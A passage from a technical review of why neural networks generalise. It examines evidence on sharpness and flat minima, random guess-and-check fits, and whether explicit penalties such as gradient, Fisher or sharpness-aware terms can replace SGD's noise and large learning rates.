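Measures based on sharpness did best overall, and adjusting them for weight size improved them. But the last row ranks networks by their settings alone, for example by assuming that a larger learning rate generalises better. When only the learning rate changed, this did about as well as measuring sharpness. So we can't tell from the correlation whether sharpness causes generalisation or merely follows the learning rate. Jiang and colleagues also tested how much each measure helps predict which of two networks generalises better when up to two of their settings are already known. For the settings where it helped least, sharpness adjusted for weight size removed about 5% of the remaining uncertainty.

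Averages like these can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports a test of 24 such measures on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. Each measure had at least one experimental condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, found several cases where lower sharpness did not bring higher test accuracy. Larger learning rates reduced sharpness, measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, at every batch size, but with large batches they sometimes no longer improved test accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation showed the same pattern. Raising the learning rate and batch size together changed sharpness without changing test accuracy, and very high dropout lowered both sharpness and test accuracy. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability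 of Deep Learning* (2017), explicitly regularised networks tended to be sharper than an unregularised one but generalised better.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with rescaling-invariant measures and newer networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization*, covering image classifiers trained from scratch and pretrained transformers fine-tuned on a specific task. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It mainly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which sometimes helped generalisation and sometimes hurt it. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike the training data.

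The question remains partly open. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe the tendency of flat minima to generalise better as fairly robust, despite counterexamples. This tendency may help to compare similar networks, but the third premise requires flatness to cause better generalisation.

### When flat networks overfit

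Flat networks that fail on new data challenge the premise more directly than sharp networks that succeed. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) constructed some in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They studied two-layer ReLU networks on a task where each input is a list of 1s and −1s and the label is the product of the first two entries.

Whether the flattest solutions generalise can depend on small details of the network. They do in networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). With bias terms, some of the flattest solutions only memorise the training examples, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail to generalise. With a simplified normalisation layer, some of the flattest solutions again fail to generalise, but the same algorithms succeed, so something other than low sharpness must explain why. *A Function-Centric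 Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both flat and sharp networks generalise perfectly on some artificial tasks.

Theorems about stable minima show more precisely when flatness helps. A two-layer ReLU network with a single input computes a line with bends, one for each active unit. A sharp bend in the middle of the data requires a unit with large weights that responds to many examples, and such a unit raises the sharpness of the loss. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021) turned this into a bound in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*. If gradient descent with square loss can stay at an exact fit f, then

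∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The left side adds up the bends in the function, with a weight g that is largest in the middle of the data and falls to zero at the edges. The limit is 9.5 at η = 0.1 and 2 at η = 0.4, so larger steps force the function to be smoother.

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended this to noisy labels in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*. Exactly fitting noisy labels at n evenly spaced inputs requires about n bends, each changing the slope by order n. The sizes of these changes add up to order n², which is far above the limit unless the learning rate is tiny. Under mild further assumptions, they prove that the squared error away from the edges falls almost as fast as n^(−4/5), which is close to the best possible rate. In this setting, large steps prevent overfitting even without gradient noise.

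Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* that flatness implies generalisation, but at a rate that deteriorates exponentially with the number of input dimensions. In many dimensions, most examples lie near the edge of the data, where a unit can respond to only a few of them. Such a unit can have large weights without adding much sharpness, so a flat network can use many of them to memorise the training data. Solutions with small weights do not have this problem, which favours weight decay over a penalty on sharpness. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so this worst-case result may overstate the difficulty in practice.

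### Guess-and-check

The other challenge to the third premise removes the optimiser. Guess-and-check repeatedly draws all of a network's weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. Among the networks that do so, the chance of ending up with a particular one depends only on how often random draws produce it.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used the method to support what they call the volume hypothesis, that solutions that generalise well occupy a much larger volume of weight space than those that do not, so almost any method of fitting the data is likely to find one. The hypothesis does not require each good minimum to be flat, because many small minima with similar generalisation can together make up a large volume, as Fan and colleagues point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025).

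Chiang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with just over 10,000 weights, to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 using between 2 and 32 training examples. The network could fit these examples while misclassifying 10,000 test images, yet randomly sampled networks that fit the training examples generalised about as well as SGD solutions with similar training loss. SGD finds solutions with lower loss, and it generalises much better when loss isn't matched. The experiments had to be small because random labelling would match 32 two-class examples only about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

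Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed much of the apparent equality between SGD and guess-and-check to SGD's starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight from between −1 and 1, which produces very large outputs. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss is so low that the gradients almost vanish and training effectively stops. Peleg and Hein compared 2,000 networks per method, trained on 16 examples to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling a layer does not change which class a ReLU network chooses.

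When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check, it improved almost all of them. Widening the networks improved SGD's accuracy but left that of guess-and-check about the same, because the extra width allowed SGD to place the decision boundary further from the examples. Deepening them reduced the accuracy of guess-and-check and either reduced SGD's accuracy or left it unchanged, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They found the same patterns in a fully connected network and a small ResNet, but again with at most 32 training examples.

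### Why random fits can generalise

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that random fits generalise if a much smaller network could have produced the labels. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the true function. Guess-and-check would find such a network after about 1/p attempts, so in effect it chooses among about 1/p candidates. A candidate that is wrong on a fraction ε of new inputs fits N random examples with a probability of at most e^(−εN). The chance that any such candidate fits them is then at most about e^(−εN)/p, which is small once N is well above

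ln(1/p)/ε.

The probability p is larger than one might expect because a wide network can copy a narrow one in many ways. Consider a network with d inputs, m hidden units and one output, in which each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. It copies a network with k hidden units if k of its units have the same incoming and outgoing weights as the units in that network, and its other m − k units have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can take any value, so only dk + m weights are fixed, and p is at least Q^−(dk+m).

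With d = 100, k = 5, m = 1,000 and Q = 16, about 42,000 examples are enough for an error below 10%. A bound that counts all 101,000 weights would require about 2.8 million. The theorem therefore explains how a network can have more weights than examples and still generalise without help from an optimiser.

Exact copying does not work with continuous weights, because the chance of drawing any particular value is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this by letting the copied weights vary slightly and switching off the extra units with negative biases. They prove that if a ReLU network of width w and depth d can approximate the true function, a random fit of width W and depth D to n examples has an error of order wdWD/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The large network has about W²D weights, so this bound improves on one proportional to the number of weights when wd is much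 smaller than W.

Their theorem also covers wrong labels, which the network must fit too. If a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, the error bound is roughly W times that fraction, apart from factors that do not depend on W. For a network 1,000 units wide, the guarantee is informative only if far fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. Madhow and Wang present no experiments and acknowledge that nobody could use this learning rule in practice.

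With noiseless data, a random fit can be exactly right. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove that the number of examples needed is at most the number of parameters, minus the dimension of the set of correct solutions, plus one. The two-parameter model has a one-dimensional curve of correct solutions, so the theorem guarantees success with two examples, though one is enough because it forces ab = 1. The theorem requires smooth units such as sigmoids, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

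Gradient descent can still matter for generalisation. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied how well a network recovers a low-rank matrix, one built from a few basic patterns, from a limited number of measurements. The network represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices. They prove that as the network becomes wider, guess-and-check, which draws random weights until some fit the data, becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. They also prove that, with linear units and suitably normalised weights, guess-and-check approaches perfect generalisation as the network becomes deeper. In their experiments, gradient descent from small starting weights generalised well at every width and depth.

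A rough explanation is that the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so the unmeasured entries can't be predicted from the measured ones. A product of many random matrices, however, is close to having a single pattern. The result for width is compatible with Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem's requirement also grows with the width of the large network. In the example above, that width accounts for 1,000 of the 1,500 fixed weights.

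### How much is left for the optimiser

Guess-and-check fails on larger training sets because networks that fit them exactly are too rare to find by chance. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) instead estimates how common each level of test accuracy is among networks that fit the training set. It uses a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and favours combinations of training and test accuracy that the walk has rarely visited. The more common a combination is, the more the walk must be biased against it to visit all combinations equally often, so the size of the bias shows how common each combination is.

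The experiments used three small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with ten classes and up to 600 training examples. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each equal to 1 or −1. The longest run took 645 hours. The table averages test accuracy over the three networks and two datasets, using the most common accuracy for random fits.

| Training examples | Random fit | Full-batch training | Mini-batch training |
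|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.1% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| 300 | 65.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| 600 | 71.0% | 81.7% | 79.5% |

The advantage of full-batch training over random fits fell from 27 percentage points to 11. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture becomes more important as data increase. They say this could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and found that typical low-loss networks often matched or beat SGD.

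The trend looks weaker when measured as a relative reduction in errors. Full-batch training made 39% fewer errors than a random fit with 30 or 300 examples, and 37% fewer with 600. The gap in percentage points therefore shrank mainly because random fits made fewer errors as the number of examples grew.

For larger networks, the available comparisons are less direct. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained a VGG13 image classifier with eleven gradient-based methods and two others. All the resulting classifiers generalised far better than a linear model, although their accuracies differed.

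Most of the accuracy above chance in these small experiments did not depend on the optimiser. With 600 examples and ten classes, random fits reached 71%, while guessing would give 10%. Networks trained with gradients made over a third fewer errors than random fits, and almost four fifths fewer in Peleg and Hein's two-digit task. This gap is substantial, but it reflects gradient-based training as a whole, including its starting weights, so it does not isolate the effect of large steps or noise. Full-batch training matched or beat mini-batches in 16 of Pakman and colleagues' 18 comparisons, so gradient noise did not cause the advantage there. They used one small learning rate throughout, so they did not test the effect of larger steps.

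## Experiments that removed the noise and added a penalty

Pakman and colleagues found no advantage from gradient noise with up to 600 training examples, but on standard image datasets very large batches, which reduce gradient noise, often lower test accuracy. Researchers have tried putting the noise back, which should recover the accuracy if the missing noise caused the drop. They have also tried adding a penalty to the loss, which should recover the accuracy without any noise if the noise works through that penalty.

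### Large batches with an equal number of steps

Hoffer and colleagues had argued that large batches do worse because they get fewer updates. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) therefore trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at every batch size, and searched for the best learning rate at each. Batch normalisation always used groups of 64 images, so its noise did not change with batch size. The learning rates in the table include the effect of momentum.

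| Batch size | Best learning rate | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 32 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 32 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Test accuracy fell by five points as the batch size rose from 2,048 to 32,768, even though the training loss fell too, so poor optimisation cannot explain the drop. Training for too long cannot explain it either, at least for batches of 16,384, where training for fewer steps did not improve accuracy.

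The pattern also appeared in a small language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. When the batch size increased from 64 to 256, the model's test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 81.7 to 92.2, while its training perplexity fell from 23.3 to 15.7. The effect was slight in a network trained to compress and reconstruct MNIST digits.

Smith, Elsen and De attribute the decline to a fall in η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which sets the strength of the noise. The stability limit stops the learning rate from growing in proportion to the batch size. When the batch size grew sixteenfold, from 2,048 to 32,768, the best learning rate grew only fourfold. But accuracy does not track the ratio exactly. At a batch size of 8,192, the ratio was an eighth of its value at 2,048, yet accuracy was only 0.3 points lower.

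They also varied the length of training, with the batch size fixed at 64. As training lengthened from 50 to 6,400 epochs, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the one that gave the highest test accuracy only halved. If large learning rates helped merely by speeding up training, the extra time should have made them unnecessary. When the researchers tuned the first and last learning rates separately, the best first rate was higher for test accuracy than for training loss and the best last rate was lower, which places the benefit of large rates early in training.

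All these results depend on one family of learning rate schedules, and they don't show whether something else could have the same effect as the noise. According to Smith, Elsen and De, Shallue and colleagues found a similar gap on ImageNet and argued that more explicit regularisation could reduce it.

### Putting noise back into large batches

Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, found a cheap way to make large batches noisier. At each step they computed gradients g₁ and g₂ on two independent batches and moved along

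αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂,

with α above one. The two weights add up to one, so the average direction is still the full gradient, but the covariance of the noise grows by a factor of α² + (1 − α)². For α = 3, this factor is 13.

The experiments used three networks trained with Adam. Each run stopped at the same low training loss, and the results are averages over ten runs. The table compares the best ordinary batch size with batches of 5,000 at the best α.

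| Data | Best ordinary batch | Test accuracy | Best α at 5,000 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 900 | 90.17% | 3 | 90.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 88.05% | 10 | 88.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 600 | 61.40% | 5 | 61.53% |

The gains are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller, so it is safest to conclude that noisy large batches matched small ones. That is still good evidence that small batches help through their noise. However, the covariance of the noise may not fully determine its effect. Measured by covariance, α = 10 with a batch of 5,000 is as noisy as an ordinary batch of about 28, well below the best ordinary batch of 100. Mori and Ueda suspect that the non-Gaussian part of small-batch noise is harmful, but have no firm explanation. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) report in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* that noise from classes of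 distribution other than SGD's can also regularise gradient descent effectively.

Simpler kinds of noise have done worse than SGD's own noise. Geiping and colleagues trained on full batches for 300 steps with settings designed for SGD and reached 75.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding random noise to the gradient lowered accuracy to 61.41%. Multiplying the gradient by random factors instead raised it to 79.25%, still far below the 95.70% of ordinary SGD. But with so few steps, the networks were poorly trained with or without the added noise.

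Orvieto and colleagues had reported that large-batch training beat small-batch training on CIFAR-10 when the added noise was negatively correlated from one step to the next. *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (Novack, Kaur and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of noise on CIFAR-100. Large-batch training with the noise reached 67.54% accuracy at the best of six settings, compared with 71.21% for small-batch training.

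### Full-batch training in stages

Geiping and colleagues then tried to match SGD without gradient noise. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, with batches of 128, a peak learning rate of 0.1, momentum and weight decay. For the full-batch runs, they computed every gradient over all 50,000 images and changed the procedure in stages. In the table, each full-batch row includes the changes from the rows above it.

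| Training | Validation accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 95.70% | 0.0017 |
| Full batch, same settings | 75.42% | 0.52 |
| Longer training, new schedule | 87.36% | 0.035 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.85% | 0.0017 |
| Gradient penalty | 94.70% | – |
| Doubled learning rate | 95.54% | 0.0016 |
| Penalty on smaller blocks | 95.68% | 0.0016 |

Full-batch training makes only 300 updates in 300 epochs, compared with 117,000 for SGD, so the full-batch runs lasted 3,000 epochs. Because full-batch training was unstable, the learning rate rose slowly to 0.4 over the first 400 steps. It then fell to about 0.1.

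The loss still jumped from time to time, so they added gradient clipping, shortening any gradient longer than 0.25 to that length without changing its direction. Clipping works like a smaller learning rate wherever the loss is steep. Label smoothing, changes to weight decay and sharpness-aware minimisation did not produce comparable gains.

At this stage the training loss was the same as SGD's, but the network still made 6.2% errors on held-out images, compared with 4.3% for SGD. The first two changes had closed 18.4 of the 20.3 points between full-batch training and SGD, mostly by improving optimisation. Regularisation has to account for the remaining 1.9 points, since the training losses were equal.

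To close it, they added the mini-batch penalty from backward error analysis, (η/4m) Σ‖∇L_k‖². Here k runs over fixed blocks of 128 images, which stayed the same throughout training, so the penalty brought in no randomness. Its gradient contains the product H_k∇L_k, which is expensive to compute exactly. They approximated it by

[∇L_k(θ + ε∇L_k) − ∇L_k(θ)] / ε,

with ε chosen so that the shifted point lies 0.01 away from θ. On the loss 5x² at x = 1, for example, the gradient is 10 and ε is 0.001. The gradient at 1.01 is 10.1, so the formula gives 0.1/0.001 = 100, which is exactly the curvature of 10 times the gradient of 10. On a neural network the result is only approximate, but it costs just one more gradient per block. A run took 3 hours and 14 minutes this way and 8 hours and 40 minutes with exact differentiation, and in a preliminary test the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy.

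The penalty raised accuracy to 94.70%, and doubling the learning rate to 0.8 raised it to 95.54%. Smaller blocks strengthen the variance part of the penalty, and blocks of 32 images brought accuracy to 95.68%.

The penalty might have improved any training method, so Geiping and colleagues also added it to SGD. Accuracy was 95.81%, within the normal variation around the 95.70% that SGD reached without it. This fits the idea that SGD already provides the penalty's benefit. With the same settings, the noise-free recipe gave slightly higher accuracy than SGD on a ResNet-50, a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121. On a VGG-16, with a looser clipping threshold, its accuracy was half a percentage point lower than SGD's.

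### Removing the remaining randomness

The full-batch runs described so far still used data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the training images each time they are used. Without augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% with its learning rate doubled.

Geiping and colleagues made ten augmented versions of each image in advance and trained on this fixed collection, to keep the extra variety without the randomness. Full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy in a single run, compared with an average of 95.20% for SGD. Without clipping and the penalty, full-batch training reached only 88.44%. A full-batch run on the fixed collection always follows the same path from given starting weights, apart from rounding errors. To check the effect of those errors, the researchers repeated the main experiment with strictly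 deterministic computation, and accuracy hardly changed.

These runs show that good generalisation on CIFAR-10 does not depend on gradient noise, but it may still depend on large steps. The final learning rate of 0.8 was eight times SGD's peak, and the loss still spiked occasionally, as expected near the edge of stability. Geiping and colleagues add that gradient descent may move chaotically even without noise, in which case a statistical description of its path could still be useful.

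It is hard to tell how much the doubled learning rate contributed. Without the penalty, doubling the rate slightly lowered accuracy, from 93.85% to 93.75%, so any benefit from larger steps depended on the penalty. But the penalty's coefficient is proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the rate also doubled the coefficient, and either change could have produced the gain. One run with a learning rate of 0.08 reached 92.19% after 40,000 steps, but it also had no clipping and a tenth of the penalty, so it provides little evidence about the effect of small steps alone.

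The explicit penalty also may not closely match the implicit one, because its coefficient follows the full-batch learning rate rather than SGD's, and because both methods used momentum, which changes the implicit penalty. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the fourth premise, namely that some explicit term can give the same accuracy as the noise.

Replacing the noise with a penalty took roughly twenty times as much computation as SGD, because full-batch training made ten times as many passes through the data and the penalty doubled the number of gradients per pass. On the tenfold dataset, each pass took another ten times as much computation. Geiping and colleagues do not recommend the procedure for practical use.

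### A penalty in place of the large learning rate

*Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) describes the complementary experiment, which keeps the mini-batches but replaces the large learning rate with a penalty on the trace of the Fisher information matrix. This trace is the average squared length of the gradient when the labels are sampled from the network's predictions instead of taken from the data. In the networks tested, it stayed close to the trace of the Hessian during training, so it also measured curvature there.

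The choice of labels makes a large difference once a network fits its data. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability p. The squared slope of the loss with respect to the network's output is (1 − p)² for the true label. Averaged over labels drawn from the predictions, it is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

At p = 0.99, the first expression is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0099, so a Fisher penalty stays about a hundred times stronger than an ordinary gradient penalty on such an example.

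In practice, Jastrzębski and colleagues penalised the squared length of the mini-batch gradient computed with sampled labels, and they updated this term only every tenth step to save time. They trained five networks at learning rates 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one. Without a penalty, the low learning rates reduced test accuracy by up to nine points, although the networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly. The table shows how much of that accuracy two penalties recovered.

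| Network and data | Best learning rate, no penalty | Small rate, gradient penalty | Small rate, Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67% | 56.44% | 56.73% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.09% | 64.42% | 66.41% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86% | 47.35% | 49.87% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 53.96% | 57.68% | 57.05% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 76.94% | 75.73% | 79.66% |

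The Fisher penalty more than made up for the small learning rate in all five cases, and the ordinary gradient penalty did so in three. A penalty with completely random labels did about as well as the Fisher penalty, so the exact distribution of the labels seems to matter little.

The timing of the Fisher penalty mattered more, because it closed the gap only if it was active early in training. In runs with a small learning rate and no penalty, the Fisher trace rose sharply within the first few epochs, which is the "explosion" of the title. These results agree with the evidence that large learning rates have their effect early, and they suggest that a penalty can change the path of training as well as rank the final solutions.

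Jastrzębski and colleagues propose that the penalty limits memorisation. When some training labels were wrong, the penalty slowed learning of the mislabelled examples more than learning of the others. With the best learning rate and augmented images, it raised accuracy by two to five points for three of the five networks and changed it by less than half a point for the other two. If the penalty only copied the effect of a large learning rate, it should have added little once the rate was at its best.

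### Which penalties work, and on which datasets

Geiping and colleagues tested their method only on CIFAR-10. Novack and colleagues compared several penalties on four image datasets, training a ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and of 5,120. They divided each large batch into micro-batches of 128 and penalised the average squared length of the micro-batch gradients. They computed these gradients with either the true labels (the gradient penalty) or labels drawn from the network's predictions (the Fisher penalty).

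The researchers used two other penalties to test which part of the gradient matters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the Jacobian, which describes how the outputs respond to the parameters, multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. The two Jacobian penalties replace this slope with equal or random weights on the outputs. The researchers tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for each method.

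| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 92.33% | 71.01% | 39.64% | 93.69% |
| Large batches | 90.00% | 66.45% | 27.71% | 90.37% |
| + gradient penalty | 91.98% | 70.22% | 37.78% | 92.77% |
| + Fisher penalty | 91.79% | 71.19% | 40.25% | 93.72% |
| + Jacobian penalty, equal weights | 90.41% | 65.95% | 22.86% | 91.76% |
| + Jacobian penalty, random weights | 90.46% | 66.41% | 26.07% | 92.08% |

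The Fisher penalty closed the whole accuracy gap between large and small batches on three datasets and most of it on CIFAR-10. The gradient penalty, which backward error analysis predicts, closed between 72% and 85% of the gap on each dataset. The Jacobian penalties closed at most about half of it and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The first two penalties may work because they give more weight to examples that the network predicts badly, where the slope of the loss is large. Adding momentum, weight decay and a falling learning rate did not change the ranking on CIFAR-100. Small batches then reached 72.59%, and large batches reached 70.58% with the gradient penalty and 72.53% with the Fisher penalty.

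The two penalties that had worked earlier failed on CIFAR-100 when the micro-batches grew to 2,560 images. Accuracy was 64.23% with the gradient penalty and 65.44% with the Fisher penalty, slightly below large-batch training without any penalty. The gradient penalty may have failed because the variance term in its modified loss is about 20 times smaller when micro-batches are 20 times larger. Raising the coefficient to restore that term would also penalise the full gradient 20 times more strongly. An effective replacement for small batches therefore seems to need information about how much gradients differ between small groups of examples.

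Novack and colleagues also found methods that worked on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. In gradient grafting, each step follows the direction of the large-batch gradient but takes its length from a single micro-batch. This gave 92.16% on CIFAR-10, close to the small-batch result, but only 68.4% on CIFAR-100, where small batches reached 71.21%. Steps of constant length gave 92.10% on CIFAR-10 and 66.83% on CIFAR-100. Novack and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from CIFAR-10 and cite the work of Geiping and colleagues as an example. Their own tests covered harder datasets but did not remove the noise completely, since a batch of 5,120 is only a tenth of CIFAR-100.

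### Noise from augmentation

Data augmentation also adds noise, because each step uses one random version of each image. Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, tested whether this noise helps too. They put several augmented versions of each image into the same batch and averaged their gradients, which reduces the noise from augmentation but leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

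With 64 different images per batch, a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 reached 74.3% with 16 augmented versions of each image and 74.1% with one. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 78.4% after 128 epochs with eight versions, and 77.9% after 512 epochs with one. In both comparisons, the network trained with less augmentation noise did slightly better, which is evidence against the noise being useful. Augmentation itself clearly helps, as the Wide-ResNet reached only 61.4% without it. Almost all of its benefit must therefore come from changing the average loss, and engineers can write that change directly into the objective.

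The next experiment kept the total batch size fixed, so that more versions per image meant fewer different images. With four versions of each image, for example, a batch of 1,024 contains only 256 different images. This reduces the noise from augmentation but increases the noise from sampling images by more, so the total noise rises. Training loss fell more slowly, as expected, but test accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 72.1% to 73.7% for the same amount of computation. On ImageNet, with batches of 4,096, it rose from 77.3% to 78.6%.

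Fort and colleagues conclude that noise from sampling images helps generalisation while noise from augmentation harms it. They suggest that augmentation noise makes training unstable, which prevents the use of stronger sampling noise or larger steps that would help more. In very long runs the pattern reversed, and augmentation noise seemed to reduce overfitting. The results fit the earlier evidence that the source and shape of the noise matter as well as its strength. They also make it less surprising that full-batch training lost only about 0.6 points when Geiping and colleagues fixed the augmented images in advance.

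### Starting SGD from a bad solution

If noise and large steps reliably steer training towards good solutions, they should also lead it away from a bad starting point. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, created such a starting point by training networks to memorise random labels. They made several copies of each image, blanked out some pixels and gave every copy its own random label. They then trained the networks on the correct labels, with batches of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.1.

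The table shows test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every version fitted the training set perfectly or almost perfectly. The weight penalty is L2.

| Training on the correct labels | Usual random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| + augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| + weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| + momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| + augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

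Plain SGD moved from the bad start by only about a fifth of the length of its final weight vector, and stopped at a solution that fitted the correct labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more for good generalisation than researchers had recognised. They believe it changes the loss even far from any minimum, which makes good solutions easier to find.

However, the starting point was deliberately bad, and the same plain SGD reached 84.8% from the usual start. The result therefore shows that the implicit bias of SGD is too weak to undo a bad start, but that bias could still be useful after a normal one. Momentum also complicates the conclusion, because it adds no term to the loss yet removed almost all of the damage by itself. Liu and colleagues used a momentum of 0.9, which makes the effective steps about ten times larger at an unchanged learning rate,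 so larger steps may explain part of this recovery. They acknowledge that unusually large learning rates might also let plain SGD escape the bad start, but they kept to standard schedules.

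## What explicit regularisers can and cannot copy

The fourth premise is that some term in the loss can reproduce whatever preference the training algorithm has. That goes beyond the experiments that replaced gradient noise or large steps with a penalty, which covered a few image classifiers. Some candidate penalties that look almost equivalent in theory have very different effects in practice, and researchers have proved that no penalty of a given kind can reproduce certain preferences.

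### What each penalty adds and what it costs

The table compares the main candidates with an ordinary gradient step. The constants γ, σ, ρ and λ set the strength of each method.

| Method | Added to the loss | Calculation at each step | Cost in ordinary gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, exact | (γ/2)‖∇L‖² | Differentiate the squared gradient length | About 3 |
| Gradient penalty, approximate | The same | A second gradient at a nearby point | About 2 |
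| Hessian trace penalty | (σ²/2) tr H | Probe the Hessian with a random vector, then differentiate | Several |
| Weight noise | Roughly the same | The gradient at randomly shifted weights | About 1 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | The rise in loss to the worst point within distance ρ | A second gradient at an uphill point | About 2 |
| Weight decay | (λ/2)‖θ‖² | Shrink every weight by a factor of 1 − ηλ | About 1 |

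*Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (Karakida, Takase and colleagues, 2022) compares the computation needed for exact and approximate gradient penalties. In a fully connected network with D layers, an ordinary gradient takes about 3D matrix multiplications. The approximate penalty takes 6D, while the exact one takes 9D and needs more memory. On residual networks, the approximate penalty ran more than twice as fast as the exact one.

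The Hessian is too large to store, but its trace is the average of vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one. A single draw of v gives a usable estimate. Adding noise to the weights penalises the trace with less computation. If each weight receives an independent random shift with mean zero and variance σ², the first-order changes in the loss average to zero, and the curvature raises the expected loss by about (σ²/2) tr H.

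### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), replaces the loss at θ with the highest loss within a distance ρ. Finding that worst point exactly would be slow, so each update approximates it:

1. Compute the mini-batch gradient g at θ.
2. Move uphill to θ′ = θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the same mini-batch at θ′.
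4. Return to θ and take the step −η∇L(θ′).

In the two-parameter model with ρ = 0.1, the SAM loss (the highest loss within distance ρ) is about 0.011 at the minimum (1, 1) and 0.046 at (3, 1/3). It therefore differs between these two perfect fits, whereas the full-batch gradient penalty is zero at both.

Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary SGD up to twice as many epochs as SAM, because SAM computes two gradients per step. With basic augmentation, SAM still reduced a Wide ResNet's test error from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100.

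SAM fits the definitions of both a regulariser and an optimiser. Its objective adds to L the rise in loss to the worst nearby point, and this added term is an explicit regulariser. If the uphill move found the true worst point, the update would follow the exact gradient of that objective. But the move is approximate, so the update is generally not the gradient of any function, and in this sense SAM is a modified optimiser. A gradient must have a symmetric matrix of derivatives. Without the division by ‖g‖, SAM's matrix is H(θ′)(I + ρH(θ)), which is symmetric only when the two Hessians give the same product in either order, and they generally do not, even in the two-parameter model.

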